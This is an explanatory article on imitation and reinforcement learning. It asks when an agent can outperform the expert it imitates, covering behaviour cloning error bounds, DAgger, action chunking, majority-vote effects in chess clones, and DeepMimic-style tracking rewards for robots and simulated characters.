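# Can a reinforcement-learning agent outperform the expert it is rewarded for imitating?

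## What it means to imitate an expert and to outperform one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Imitation learning instead trains the agent to behave like an expert, using recordings of someone or something that already performs the task. Many systems combine the two by giving the agent extra reward for resembling the expert. Such an agent can outperform the expert, although one might expect a copy to be at best as good as its model. In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) trained a simulated robot arm this way, and it became better at picking up and placing an object than the controller it had imitated. How surprising that is depends largely on who the expert was and what counts as better.

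### A robot arm that picks and places

In a pick-and-place task, a robot arm has to grip an object lying on a table and carry it to a target position. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, the opening of the gripper, the positions of the object and the target and, in the simulation of Thumm and colleagues, the position of a person working nearby. An *action* is what the agent does in one step. Here it consists of four numbers, three to move the gripper in space and one to open or close it. The Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a standard simulated version of the task, uses the same kind of small displacements and runs at 25 control steps a second.

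A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s, and learning means changing the network's parameters. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to the end.

The *task reward* is the reward for what the designer wants done, regardless of how the expert does it. For the arm it can be 1 at the moment the object reaches the target, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step:

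R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, an arm that succeeds at step 50 gets a return of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, one that succeeds at step 100 gets about 0.37, and one that never succeeds gets 0. Discounting therefore favors faster success even though the reward itself doesn't depend on time. The best policy is the one with the highest average return over episodes.

A *sparse reward* is given only on success, which makes learning hard. Suppose a robot must reach an object, close its gripper around it, lift it and carry it to a target. If an untrained policy moves more or less at random and gets each stage right one time in twenty, only one attempt in 160,000 earns any reward. As long as every return is zero, the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing one action over another. The designer can instead write a dense reward, such as one that grows as the gripper nears the object, but must then decide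 in advance what counts as progress. Another option is to use recordings of an expert, which contain the states that lead to success.

### Who the experts are, and why they fall short

The word "expert" carries no promise of excellence here. It means the person, program or model that supplies the behaviour to imitate.

The expert is often a controller that someone wrote by hand. Thumm and colleagues wrote one for each of their tasks. It moves the gripper in proportion to the remaining distance and also follows some rules of thumb. Such programs are consistent, but only in the conditions they were written for. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) scripted a simulated humanoid robot to pick up a parcel, turn it and insert it into a receptacle. In preliminary runs, the script succeeded in 63 of 64 episodes at normal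 speed. When the movements after the grasp were three times as fast, it succeeded in one of 64. Thumm and colleagues also added random disturbances to their controller's actions to make the recordings more varied, so the recorded arm moves less steadily than the controller alone would move it.

Motion capture records the positions and velocities of a moving person or animal, but not the actions, because a camera cannot measure the forces in a muscle. The learner usually also has a different body, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) discusses as the embodiment problem. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters on motion-capture clips, and copied the joint rotations of some clips onto a model of Atlas, a humanoid robot with almost four times the mass of their simulated human. A running policy trained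 on the simulated human scored 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was transferred unchanged to Atlas. A policy trained on Atlas with the same clip scored 0.846. The recorded movement was therefore still a good guide for the heavier body, even though the actions that produced it on the lighter body did not work.

A teleoperator, who steers the robot remotely, may understand the task perfectly and still perform it badly, because everything passes through an interface. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) measured this effect in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. When they added 200 milliseconds of delay to a simulated arm, the time operators needed to reach a small target doubled from about 13 to 26 seconds, as people overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and corrected. In another test, operators picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind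 the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when one pair of hand controllers drove every part of the body in turn, and 16.7 seconds when the headset and some automatic control took over part of the work. The interface therefore accounted for more than half of the original time.

Policies trained on the recordings reproduce such faults. The Maniformer team trained policies on demonstrations with needless detours, and the policies kept about 90% of the extra path length. In *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), one operator recorded 50 demonstrations with each of two methods for mapping human arm movements onto the robot. Policies trained on the better method's data succeeded about three times as often as those trained on the other's. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar,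 Xu and colleagues had already found that results depend on the quality of the demonstrations, based on tests of six learning algorithms and eight tasks.

The expert can also be another trained model. A large language model can supply the answers that a smaller one learns to match. In robotics, a policy trained in simulation can teach one that has to work from camera images, as in *ReDOA* (2026). The most likely fault in such an expert is that its goals or circumstances differ from the student's. The simulated teacher in *ReDOA* had learned efficient movements, some of which passed closer to the object than a human demonstrator would go. Whether those movements are skillful or reckless depends on how precisely the student can locate the object.

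### Four uses of a recording

An *expert trajectory* is a recorded sequence of the states an expert passed through, with or without the actions it took. A designer can use the trajectory, or the expert itself, in four ways, each with different requirements.

- The expert's actions can serve as labels to copy. This is *behaviour cloning*: supervised learning of the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs recorded actions, but no reward and no trial and error. An early success was ALVINN, a project of 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University in which a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.
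- The recording can be a source of reward. An *imitation reward* is any reward for resembling the expert. If it measures closeness to the expert's states it is a *tracking reward*, which works even without recorded actions. If it compares the agent's action with the one the expert would choose in the same state, it is an *action-based imitation reward*.
- The recorded states can be starting points. Under *reference-state initialisation*, a training episode may begin with the gripper already closed around the object, so that success is only a few steps away. In a simulator this is easy to arrange. On a physical robot someone has to put the arm and the object in place.
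- The expert can act as a guide during training, when the algorithm asks what it would do in a state the agent has just reached. No recording can fully replace this, because a learner wanders into states that the expert never visited. A script or a model can answer millions of such queries; a person cannot.

These uses can be combined freely. Thumm and colleagues tried everything on this list except behaviour cloning, which they rejected because it only copies the expert and often fails to generalise to the task.

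### From walking figures to DeepMimic

The idea of rewarding an agent for resembling a demonstration is older than deep learning. In *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), a robot arm had to swing up a pendulum after a demonstration. Copying the demonstrated movement was not enough, so the robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own attempts. In computer animation, Sharon and van de Panne's *Synthesis of Controllers for Stylized Planar Bipedal Walking* (2005) searched for controllers that kept a two-dimensional walking figure close to a target motion, even when the target was physically impossible. DeepLoco (2017) added an imitation term to the reward of a neural-network controller, but only for an armless walking biped that always began from fixed starting states. DeepMimic (2018) combined a tracking reward with a task reward, started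 episodes from states in the recording, and produced backflips, cartwheels and spin kicks from clips a few seconds long. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) applied a similar reward to legged robots, and Thumm and colleagues later took the form of their tracking reward and their choice of starting states from DeepMimic.

### Resembling the expert is not doing the task

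A robot arm might follow the expert's path almost perfectly but close its gripper a centimetre to the left of the object, and so carry nothing to the target. If the imitation reward compares only the arm's joints, this agent collects nearly all of it but earns a task return of zero. Another arm might approach from the opposite side and deliver the object by a route the expert never took. It would score badly for imitation but earn the full task reward.

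Peng and colleagues trained a simulated character to imitate a baseball pitch and measured how often its ball hit a randomly placed target. The ball hit in 5% of trials when the character was trained with only the imitation reward, and in 75% when they added a task reward. For a spin kick at a target, the figures were 19% and 99%. The person in the motion-capture clip had not been aiming at those targets, so even a perfect imitation would usually have missed.

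Measures of imitation can also rank agents in the wrong order. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes an agent that follows the teacher's trajectory but stops just short of the goal. A score based on distance from that trajectory can rank this agent above one that reaches the goal by another route. Policies that copy actions are usually scored by their error in predicting the demonstrator's next action. In one experiment in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), lower error went with better real performance almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.98. In other settings the correlation was weak, with no visible pattern to the exceptions.

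No agent can beat the expert on the imitation score, because the score measures resemblance to the expert, so the expert already has the highest possible score. An agent can outperform the expert only on the task return or some other measure of the task.

### Better than what?

A claim that an agent "beats the demonstrations" may refer to the expert itself, to its recorded trajectories, or to a cloned copy of the expert. In the parcel experiment of Enwerem and colleagues, the scripted expert succeeded in 84% of trials at double speed, and a policy cloned from its recordings succeeded in 53%. An agent that succeeded in 70% of trials at this speed would outperform the clone but not the expert. The recordings contained no failures because the researchers had kept only the 297 successful episodes out of 300, which made the recordings look better than the expert. Added noise, as in Thumm and colleagues'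 data, can make the recordings worse than the expert, so an agent may surpass them without matching the expert.

The clone is usually the easiest of these to beat, and many reported gains are over a clone. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained real robots on eight tasks, including folding towels and pouring. Two kinds of cloned policy succeeded in 45% and 68% of trials on average, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. The operators who recorded the demonstrations may well have succeeded nearly every time too, so these figures don't show that the robots outperformed them. For one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, Lei and colleagues did compare the robot with the operator who had supplied the demonstrations. In equal time, the robot completed 20 successful trials, the operator 17 and a novice 13. The robot therefore outperformed the expert on this task, but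 the expert was working by remote control and would presumably have been quicker pushing the block by hand.

Researchers often score an agent by dividing its return by the expert's, after subtracting a random policy's return from each. A score of 1 means the agent matches the expert, but according to the 2024 survey of metrics, that may be worth little. The score depends on the choice of expert, and the simplest way to report a value above 1 is to pick a weak one. For example, if the random policy earns 0 and the best possible return is 100, an agent that earns 75 scores 1.0 against an expert that earns 75, and 0.75 against an expert that earns 100.

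The measure of the task matters as much as the opponent. Success rate and speed can point in opposite directions, as they did in *RePace* (2026), where a robot arm learned to stack cups either from the original demonstrations or from a sped-up version. With the originals it succeeded in 71.9% of trials and took 41.6 seconds when it did. With the faster version it succeeded in 68.8% and took 21.4 seconds. The discount factor decides which policy has the higher return. Take one step per second and treat the average time as fixed, so that the expected return is the success rate times γ raised to the number of seconds:

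| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Sped-up demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The order flips at a γ of about 0.998. The same problem arises with the student policy in *ReDOA*, which worked more efficiently than a policy cloned from human demonstrations but had a success rate 8 percentage points lower.

An agent and an expert can also be compared on the range of conditions they handle. If a test reuses the starting positions from the recordings, an agent can equal the expert by replaying what it has memorised, so a fair test varies them. Lei and colleagues changed the task itself by testing a pouring policy trained with nuts on water, and it succeeded in 90% of trials. A narrow test can hide a difference between agent and expert. With the parcel robot, the scripted expert and its clone both succeeded every time at normal speed, and the 31-point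 gap appeared only at double speed, which was still within the range the demonstrations covered.

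## Why behaviour cloning copies the expert

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action a in each recorded state s. For a policy with adjustable parameters θ and N recorded pairs of state and action, training usually means minimising the log loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the actions the expert took. When actions are continuous, such as the displacement of a gripper, designers often instead minimise the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's.

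The task reward appears in neither formula, so the loss depends on whether the expert took an action, not on whether the action was good. If the designer of a pick-and-place robot decided that the object should be knocked off the table instead, the task reward would change completely, but the same recordings would still produce the same clone.

A perfect learner reproduces the expert's mistakes at the same rate. If the expert closes the gripper too early on one approach in ten, the policy with the lowest log loss closes it too early with probability 0.1. A policy that matches the expert's action probabilities in every state also visits each state as often as the expert does, so it earns the same average return under any reward function. Real learners make additional errors, which can reduce the return far more than the error rate suggests.

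### How small errors add up

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from screen images and a person's steering. It predicts the person's steering well, even on images held back from training, yet the car soon drives off the road. After one slightly wrong turn, the car leaves the middle of the road, the screen shows a view that is rare in the training images, and the next prediction is worse. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph.

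Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π, so that lower is better. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the clone has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar states and errs at the familiar rate. After a mistake at step t, the worst case is that it pays the full cost for all T − t + 1 steps that remain. With the same error rate at every step, the extra cost is at most

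ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Mistakes that cluster early in the task can cost more than this, but never more than T²ε. The general result is therefore

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π* is the expert. Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

The bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1, including 1 minus the original cost, so the clone cannot be *better* than the expert by more than T²ε either. As the error rate falls to zero, the clone's performance approaches the expert's from above or below. More data and a better network therefore bring the clone closer to the expert's level, even when that level is low.

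A clone that errs in 1% of steps and never recovers is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, so its expected number of steps off course is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the task. If it recovers immediately, each mistake puts it off course for one step.

| Steps in the task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, immediate recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
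| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

If a clone never recovers from an error, doubling a short task from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the number of steps it spends off course. In long tasks the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps. The table also shows how much recovery matters. Over 100 steps, a clone that errs in 1% of steps spends 1 step off course if it recovers at once and about 9 if it needs ten steps to recover. A clone that errs a tenth as often but never recovers spends about 5.

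Recordings of a good expert contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this problem in the game Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its clone often ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because no recording showed how to get away, and adding more recordings of the same expert didn't help.

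### When the length of the task matters

The bound treats ε as given, although a longer episode also supplies more recorded actions to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that this can cancel the effect of length entirely. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the clone uses one policy for all steps. If the clone minimises the log loss over n recorded episodes, the probability that it departs from the expert *anywhere* in an episode is at most about c/n, where c depends on the number of candidate policies. The error rate per step is then about c/(nT), and the bound gives an extra cost of cT/n. If the costs of a whole episode add up to at most 1, as when only final success counts, the extra cost is c/n, which does not depend on the length T.

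This result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's own. In robotics they often don't, because the robot has different sensors or a different body. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that such a learner has to make mistakes somewhere and must interact with the environment to find out which ones harm its performance most. The cloning loss cannot provide this information, because closing the gripper a centimetre too far to the left adds the same amount to the loss whether the gripper is in empty air or next to the object.

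Continuous actions cause a different problem, because both the 2010 bound and the 2024 result rely on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. A clone can do this with chess moves or words, but its predicted gripper displacement will practically never equal the expert's to the last decimal. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the average error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1.

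They then proved that the damage can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. For one family of problems, the clone's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a fixed ceiling. 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. If the prediction error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, offsetting another 100 steps would take about 130 times as many recordings.

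The result is surprising because these problems look harmless. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away with or without the expert in control. But the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. In the proof, the recordings fit two different pairs of system and expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a clone that imitates well on the recorded states risks amplifying its own errors. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, even random actions ended up doing better than the policies learned from the expert.

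The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings, including those that also know the reward. It assumes that the clone is a smooth function of the current state, apart from random noise that is the same in all states. It is also a worst-case result, so such problems exist, but an ordinary pick-and-place task need not be one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the surrounding states. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that relies only on ordinary expert recordings can rule out exponential growth.

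### Two repairs without further help from the expert

Robot designers were already using techniques that turn out to avoid these results. In *action chunking*, the policy looks at the state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent the exponential growth. In a stable system, a deviation shrinks while the sequence runs, and the clone cannot react to it wrongly. If the sequences are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the prediction error, however long the task is. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability. The proof also assumes that the clone would be stable if the system behaved as the clone's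 predictions imply, though these predictions may be wrong.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses where the gripper should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose sharply when the policy executed slightly more actions before taking a new observation. Predicting a long sequence was not enough unless the policy also executed several of its actions. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

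For unstable systems, researchers changed the recordings instead. While the expert acts, the computer adds random noise to each action before executing it, but records the action the expert intended. The noise repeatedly pushes the expert slightly off course, so the recordings show how to return. With this method, the clone's error is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to the length of the task. The guarantee requires smooth dynamics, a smooth expert and clone, and an expert who can recover from small disturbances.

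On HalfCheetah, adding fairly strong noise to the expert's actions improved the clone when the recordings contained the intended actions, but ruined it when they contained the noisy ones. Some recordings should also be free of noise, since noise shifts the expert's average path. With these precautions, a single round of data collection did about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert.

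### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The best-known method that does go back to the expert is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. It starts with an ordinary clone, which performs the task. For every state the clone reaches, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken there. In the driving game, a person watches the program drive and gives the correct steering angle, but the program's own steering stays in control. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats. If the learner keeps drifting towards the edge of the road, the data soon include the correct steering for that position.

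The guarantee improves accordingly. Let ε now be the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If the expert can repair any mistake in one step, u is 1, and the bound for the example with 100 steps and a 1% error rate is one step of extra cost. If the repair takes ten steps, the bound is ten. Next to a cliff, one mistake may ruin the whole remaining task, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again T²ε. The full proof that DAgger finds such a policy also assumes conditions on the learning algorithm. According to Bagnell, the formal results cover methods such as linear predictors, but DAgger often works well with methods they don't cover.

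Ross and colleagues tested it on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Bagnell reports that plain clones fall off three or four times a lap. No amount of extra recordings from the expert's own laps eliminates these falls.

DAgger corrects the drift but still trains the learner to copy the expert, because every label it adds is the action the expert prefers. An expert who always takes a slow route to the object will recommend the slow route from the new states too. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observed that methods of this kind neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions. They proposed a version that replaces the expert's preferred action with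 an estimate of the total cost of taking an action and then letting the expert take over.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry an object past a box. The expert would go around the box, which would take 10 steps. Lifting the object over the box and then letting the expert finish would take 6. DAgger gives its learner the label "go around", but a learner that is given both step counts can choose the faster route. A policy that always chooses the action with the lowest count, assuming the expert takes over afterwards, is never worse than the expert on average. It is better whenever it reaches a state where some action has a lower count than the expert's. This learner can outperform its expert because it knows how many steps each action would lead to, which is information that cloning doesn't use.

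### Clones that beat noisy experts

Cloning merely copies the expert, with one important exception. A clone can outperform its expert without knowing the reward if the expert's errors are random and the clone leaves them out.

Suppose a task has 20 decisions, and the expert makes the right choice 95% of the time and otherwise errs at random. The expert gets all 20 right in 36% of attempts. A perfect clone learns the same probabilities, so it succeeds equally often if it samples its actions from them. But if it always takes the most likely action, it gets all 20 right in every attempt. Lowering a language model's temperature setting works similarly, because it makes the model choose the most likely options more often.

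Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that this works for a single expert who acts optimally apart from random slips. The result is consistent with the bound on how far a clone can differ from its expert, because the clone now departs from the expert's probabilities by design. The right action must be the expert's most likely one. Suppose that at one of the 20 decisions the expert is right only 40% of the time and makes the same wrong choice the other 60%. The expert's success rate falls to 15%, but a clone that always takes the most likely action fails every time, because it always makes that wrong choice.

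With many experts, the most likely action is the one that most of them would choose, so a clone that picks it is following their majority vote. If each position has two possible moves, each player finds the right one in 60% of positions, and their errors are independent, then a majority of three players is right in 65% of positions and a majority of 101 in about 98%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right in 60%, however many vote. Sampling at the normal temperature brings no such gain, because it is equivalent to picking a player at random for each move. The result is an average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score.

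To test this, the team trained three networks to predict the next move in human games from the chess site Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The team rated the networks by playing them against the chess program Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the first two both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. At the normal temperature, they didn't surpass those players.

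Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. At low temperature, the first network's estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places. The network has to combine what different players did in similar positions, not just take a vote on each exact position, because most positions after the opening occur only once in the data.

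The third network did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and they found that the stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The comparison involves only three networks, so it supports this explanation but does not settle it. A simulation with artificial experts also supported it, as the clone beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low. The networks removed errors from play that already contained the better moves, and the team stresses that it saw no sign of them finding ideas beyond those of the human players.

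A clone trained on robot recordings to minimise the squared distance between its actions and the expert's learns the average of the expert's actions in each state, so disturbances that average to zero cancel out. A clone of the disturbed controller in the experiments of Thumm and colleagues could therefore outperform the recordings, but at best it would match the controller without the disturbances. Consistent faults, such as the needless detours in the Maniformer team's demonstrations, do not cancel out.

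## Rewarding an agent for staying close to the expert's states

A cloned policy needs the expert's actions and gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A tracking reward removes both limits, because the agent learns by trial and error which actions keep it close to the expert's recorded states. Thumm and colleagues added such a reward to their robot arm's task reward. Without a task reward, the agent is rewarded only for resembling the expert, so any advantage it gains over the expert must be a by-product.

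### The reward in DeepMimic

Peng and colleagues built DeepMimic's tracking reward from four terms:

r = 0.65 r_pose + 0.1 r_velocity + 0.15 r_hands and feet + 0.1 r_centre of mass

Each term has the form exp(−cE), where E is a sum of squared errors and c is a positive constant. A term equals 1 when there is no error and falls towards 0 as the error grows, faster when c is larger. The weights add up to 1, so a perfect match earns a reward of 1.

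| Term | Weight | What it compares | c | Single error that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.65 | Rotation of every joint | 2 | 0.59 radians (34°) |
| Velocity | 0.1 | Angular velocity of every joint | 0.1 | 2.6 radians per second |
| Hands and feet | 0.15 | Position of each hand and foot | 40 | 13 cm |
| Centre of mass | 0.1 | Position of the centre of mass | 10 | 26 cm |

Suppose that at one step an elbow is off by 0.5 radians and a hand by 10 cm, and everything else is perfect. The pose term is exp(−2 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.61 and the term for hands and feet is exp(−40 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.67, so

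r ≈ 0.65 × 0.61 + 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.67 + 0.1 ≈ 0.69

The reward has a separate term for hands and feet because small angle errors near the trunk become large position errors at the end of a limb. A hip that is off by 0.1 radians lowers the pose term by only 2%. But it moves the foot at the end of an 80 cm leg by about 8 cm, which lowers the hand-and-foot term by 23%, and a misplaced foot can make the character fall.

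The exponential also makes the reward almost flat far from the clip. If a hand is 50 cm away from where it should be, moving it to 40 cm raises its term from almost 0 to only 0.002, so the agent gets very little reward for the improvement. The errors of all joints add up inside the exponent, so four joints that are each off by 0.5 radians reduce the pose term to 0.14. An untrained character whose movements are far from the clip therefore learns little from this reward, which is one reason DeepMimic starts training episodes from states in the clip.

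### Finding the actions

DeepMimic's clips contain only poses, from which the program computes velocities. They don't include actions, so the policy has to find its own. Thirty times a second, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the joint towards that angle, with more force the further the joint is from it.

The policy can't just use the clip's angles as targets, because the controller applies no torque to a joint at rest at its target angle, and a knee that has to carry the body would give way. If the controller applies 500 newton-metres for each radian between the joint's angle and its target, and the knee needs 50 newton-metres, the target must be 0.1 radians beyond the angle in the clip. The right offset changes with the character's weight, speed and contact with the ground. No motor moves the pelvis through the air, so to follow a jump the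 character also has to push off hard enough beforehand.

DeepMimic trains its characters with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher return than expected. Each humanoid skill took between 41 and 191 million steps to learn, and 60 million steps correspond to about 23 days of continuous movement. The method also works for motions that no one has performed. Peng and colleagues trained a Tyrannosaurus and a dragon to walk from poses an artist drew, and they earned 98% and 99% of the highest possible return.

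### Which moment to compare with

DeepMimic's reward compares the character with the clip's pose at the time given by a clock, which runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at its end. The policy also receives the clock's value as an input. An agent that performs the motion perfectly but late loses reward. If a hand moves at 1 metre per second and the agent is 0.2 seconds behind, the hand is 20 cm from its target and the hand's reward term falls to 0.20.

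Suppose the expert uses a robot arm to carry an object to the target in 10 seconds, and the agent follows exactly the same path in 5. If the reward compares their positions at each moment, the agent is in the wrong place almost throughout, and it can collect the full reward only by slowing down to the expert's pace. Peng and colleagues also describe the fixed clock as a limitation, because it prevents the character from adjusting its timing after a disturbance.

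The alternative is to compare the agent with the nearest point on the expert's path. The faster arm then gets the full reward at every step, but so does an arm that stops halfway and stays there. This reward can also fail to enforce the order of events. If it compares only positions, an arm that should lower its gripper, grasp an object and rise again can turn round early and skip the grasp without losing reward, because it passes the same positions on the way down and on the way up. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) studies demonstrations whose timing differs from the learner's. It argues that a reward computed from one moment at a time fails when subgoals must be reached in order, because the correct reward then depends on everything the agent has done so far.

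Many recent systems keep the clock but relax another requirement. In *Shooting for Contact* (2026), a clock selects the pose to imitate, but the user can change the commanded speed at any time, and the program switches to the recorded gait that fits best. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) rewards a humanoid robot's joint movements throughout, but its position in the world only at a few key moments. *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026) has no reward term for the robot's position on the floor, so a robot that walks well but drifts to one side keeps its reward. DeepMimic can also use several clips at once, rewarding the character for matching whichever clip fits best at that moment. With five clips of walking and turning, the character mostly matched the forward walk on straight stretches and the turning clips when its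 target direction changed. With clips as different as a front flip and a side flip, a policy sometimes learned only some of them.

### Learned instead of hand-written rewards

A designer has to choose the weights and constants in DeepMimic's reward, and values that suit walking may work badly for a cartwheel. The designer can instead train a second neural network to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and reward the agent when the network fails to do so. *AMP* (2021) does this with short pieces of movement and doesn't track the time within a clip, so the agent has to move in the style of the clips but need not follow any of them. A later method called ADD (Adversarial Differential Discriminator) does make the agent follow a particular clip. Its network learns which errors to penalise from the differences between the agent's state and the clip's.

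*MimicKit* (Peng, 2025) compared the three methods on 11 motions, with five training runs each. The table gives the average position error in centimetres for four of the motions, and the spread between runs.

| Motion | DeepMimic | AMP | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 13.2 ± 2.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Run | 1.3 ± 0.2 | 16.3 ± 0.8 | 16.5 ± 1.7 |
| Backflip | 11.1 ± 5.4 | 26.7 ± 1.5 | 6.2 ± 0.1 |
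| Cartwheel | 14.4 ± 15.3 | 7.6 ± 0.6 | 1.7 ± 0.0 |

Of the 11 motions, DeepMimic was the most accurate on five and ADD on five, and they tied on walking. The spread for the cartwheel suggests that DeepMimic's hand-written reward worked well in some runs and badly in others, while ADD was much more consistent. However, Peng had switched off a rule that normally ends a training episode when the pose strays too far from the clip, because AMP cannot use it. With the rule on, accuracy and consistency generally improve a lot.

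The error measure also puts AMP at a disadvantage. It compares positions at the same instant, including the character's place on the floor, so an agent that runs with perfect form but slightly too slowly scores badly. This may also explain why ADD had the largest position error on running but the smallest joint-velocity error. AMP's developers stretched or compressed the timeline to line up the two movements before measuring its accuracy. Peng considers AMP better suited to new tasks and DeepMimic better suited to exact replication, because a tracking reward tends to produce policies that cannot depart far from the clip.

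### What the highest-scoring agent does

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh et al., 2025) sets two conditions for a valid imitation reward. The reward must be highest when the agent visits the exact states of the reference motion, and near those states it must fall steadily as the agent moves away. DeepMimic's reward meets the first condition, so an agent rewarded only for tracking does best by reproducing the recording perfectly. If the recorded expert takes a detour, an agent that takes a shortcut instead gets less than the full reward.

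Even reproducing the expert's motion can be hard. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match throughout, Peng and colleagues' humanoid scored 0.985 for walking and 0.951 for running, but 0.729 for a backflip and 0.485 for a front flip.

The agent can still learn behavior that isn't in the recording, because it collects its reward in a simulation where things go wrong. Suppose a running character earns 0.95 per step, at 30 steps per second, and stumbles with ten seconds left in the episode. If it takes a wide sideways step that isn't in the clip, its reward may drop to 0.5 for a second, so it loses 13.5 before discounting. If it falls and the episode ends, it loses 285. The policy with the highest return therefore deviates from the expert's motion when it needs to do so to recover and resume imitating.

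To test this ability, Peng and colleagues pushed each character at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, halfway through the motion. They increased the force in steps of 10 newtons until the character fell.

| Skill | Largest forward push survived (N) | Largest sideways push survived (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 240 | 300 |
| Run | 720 | 300 |
| Spin kick | 690 | 600 |
| Cartwheel | 200 | 470 |
| Backflip | 440 | 100 |

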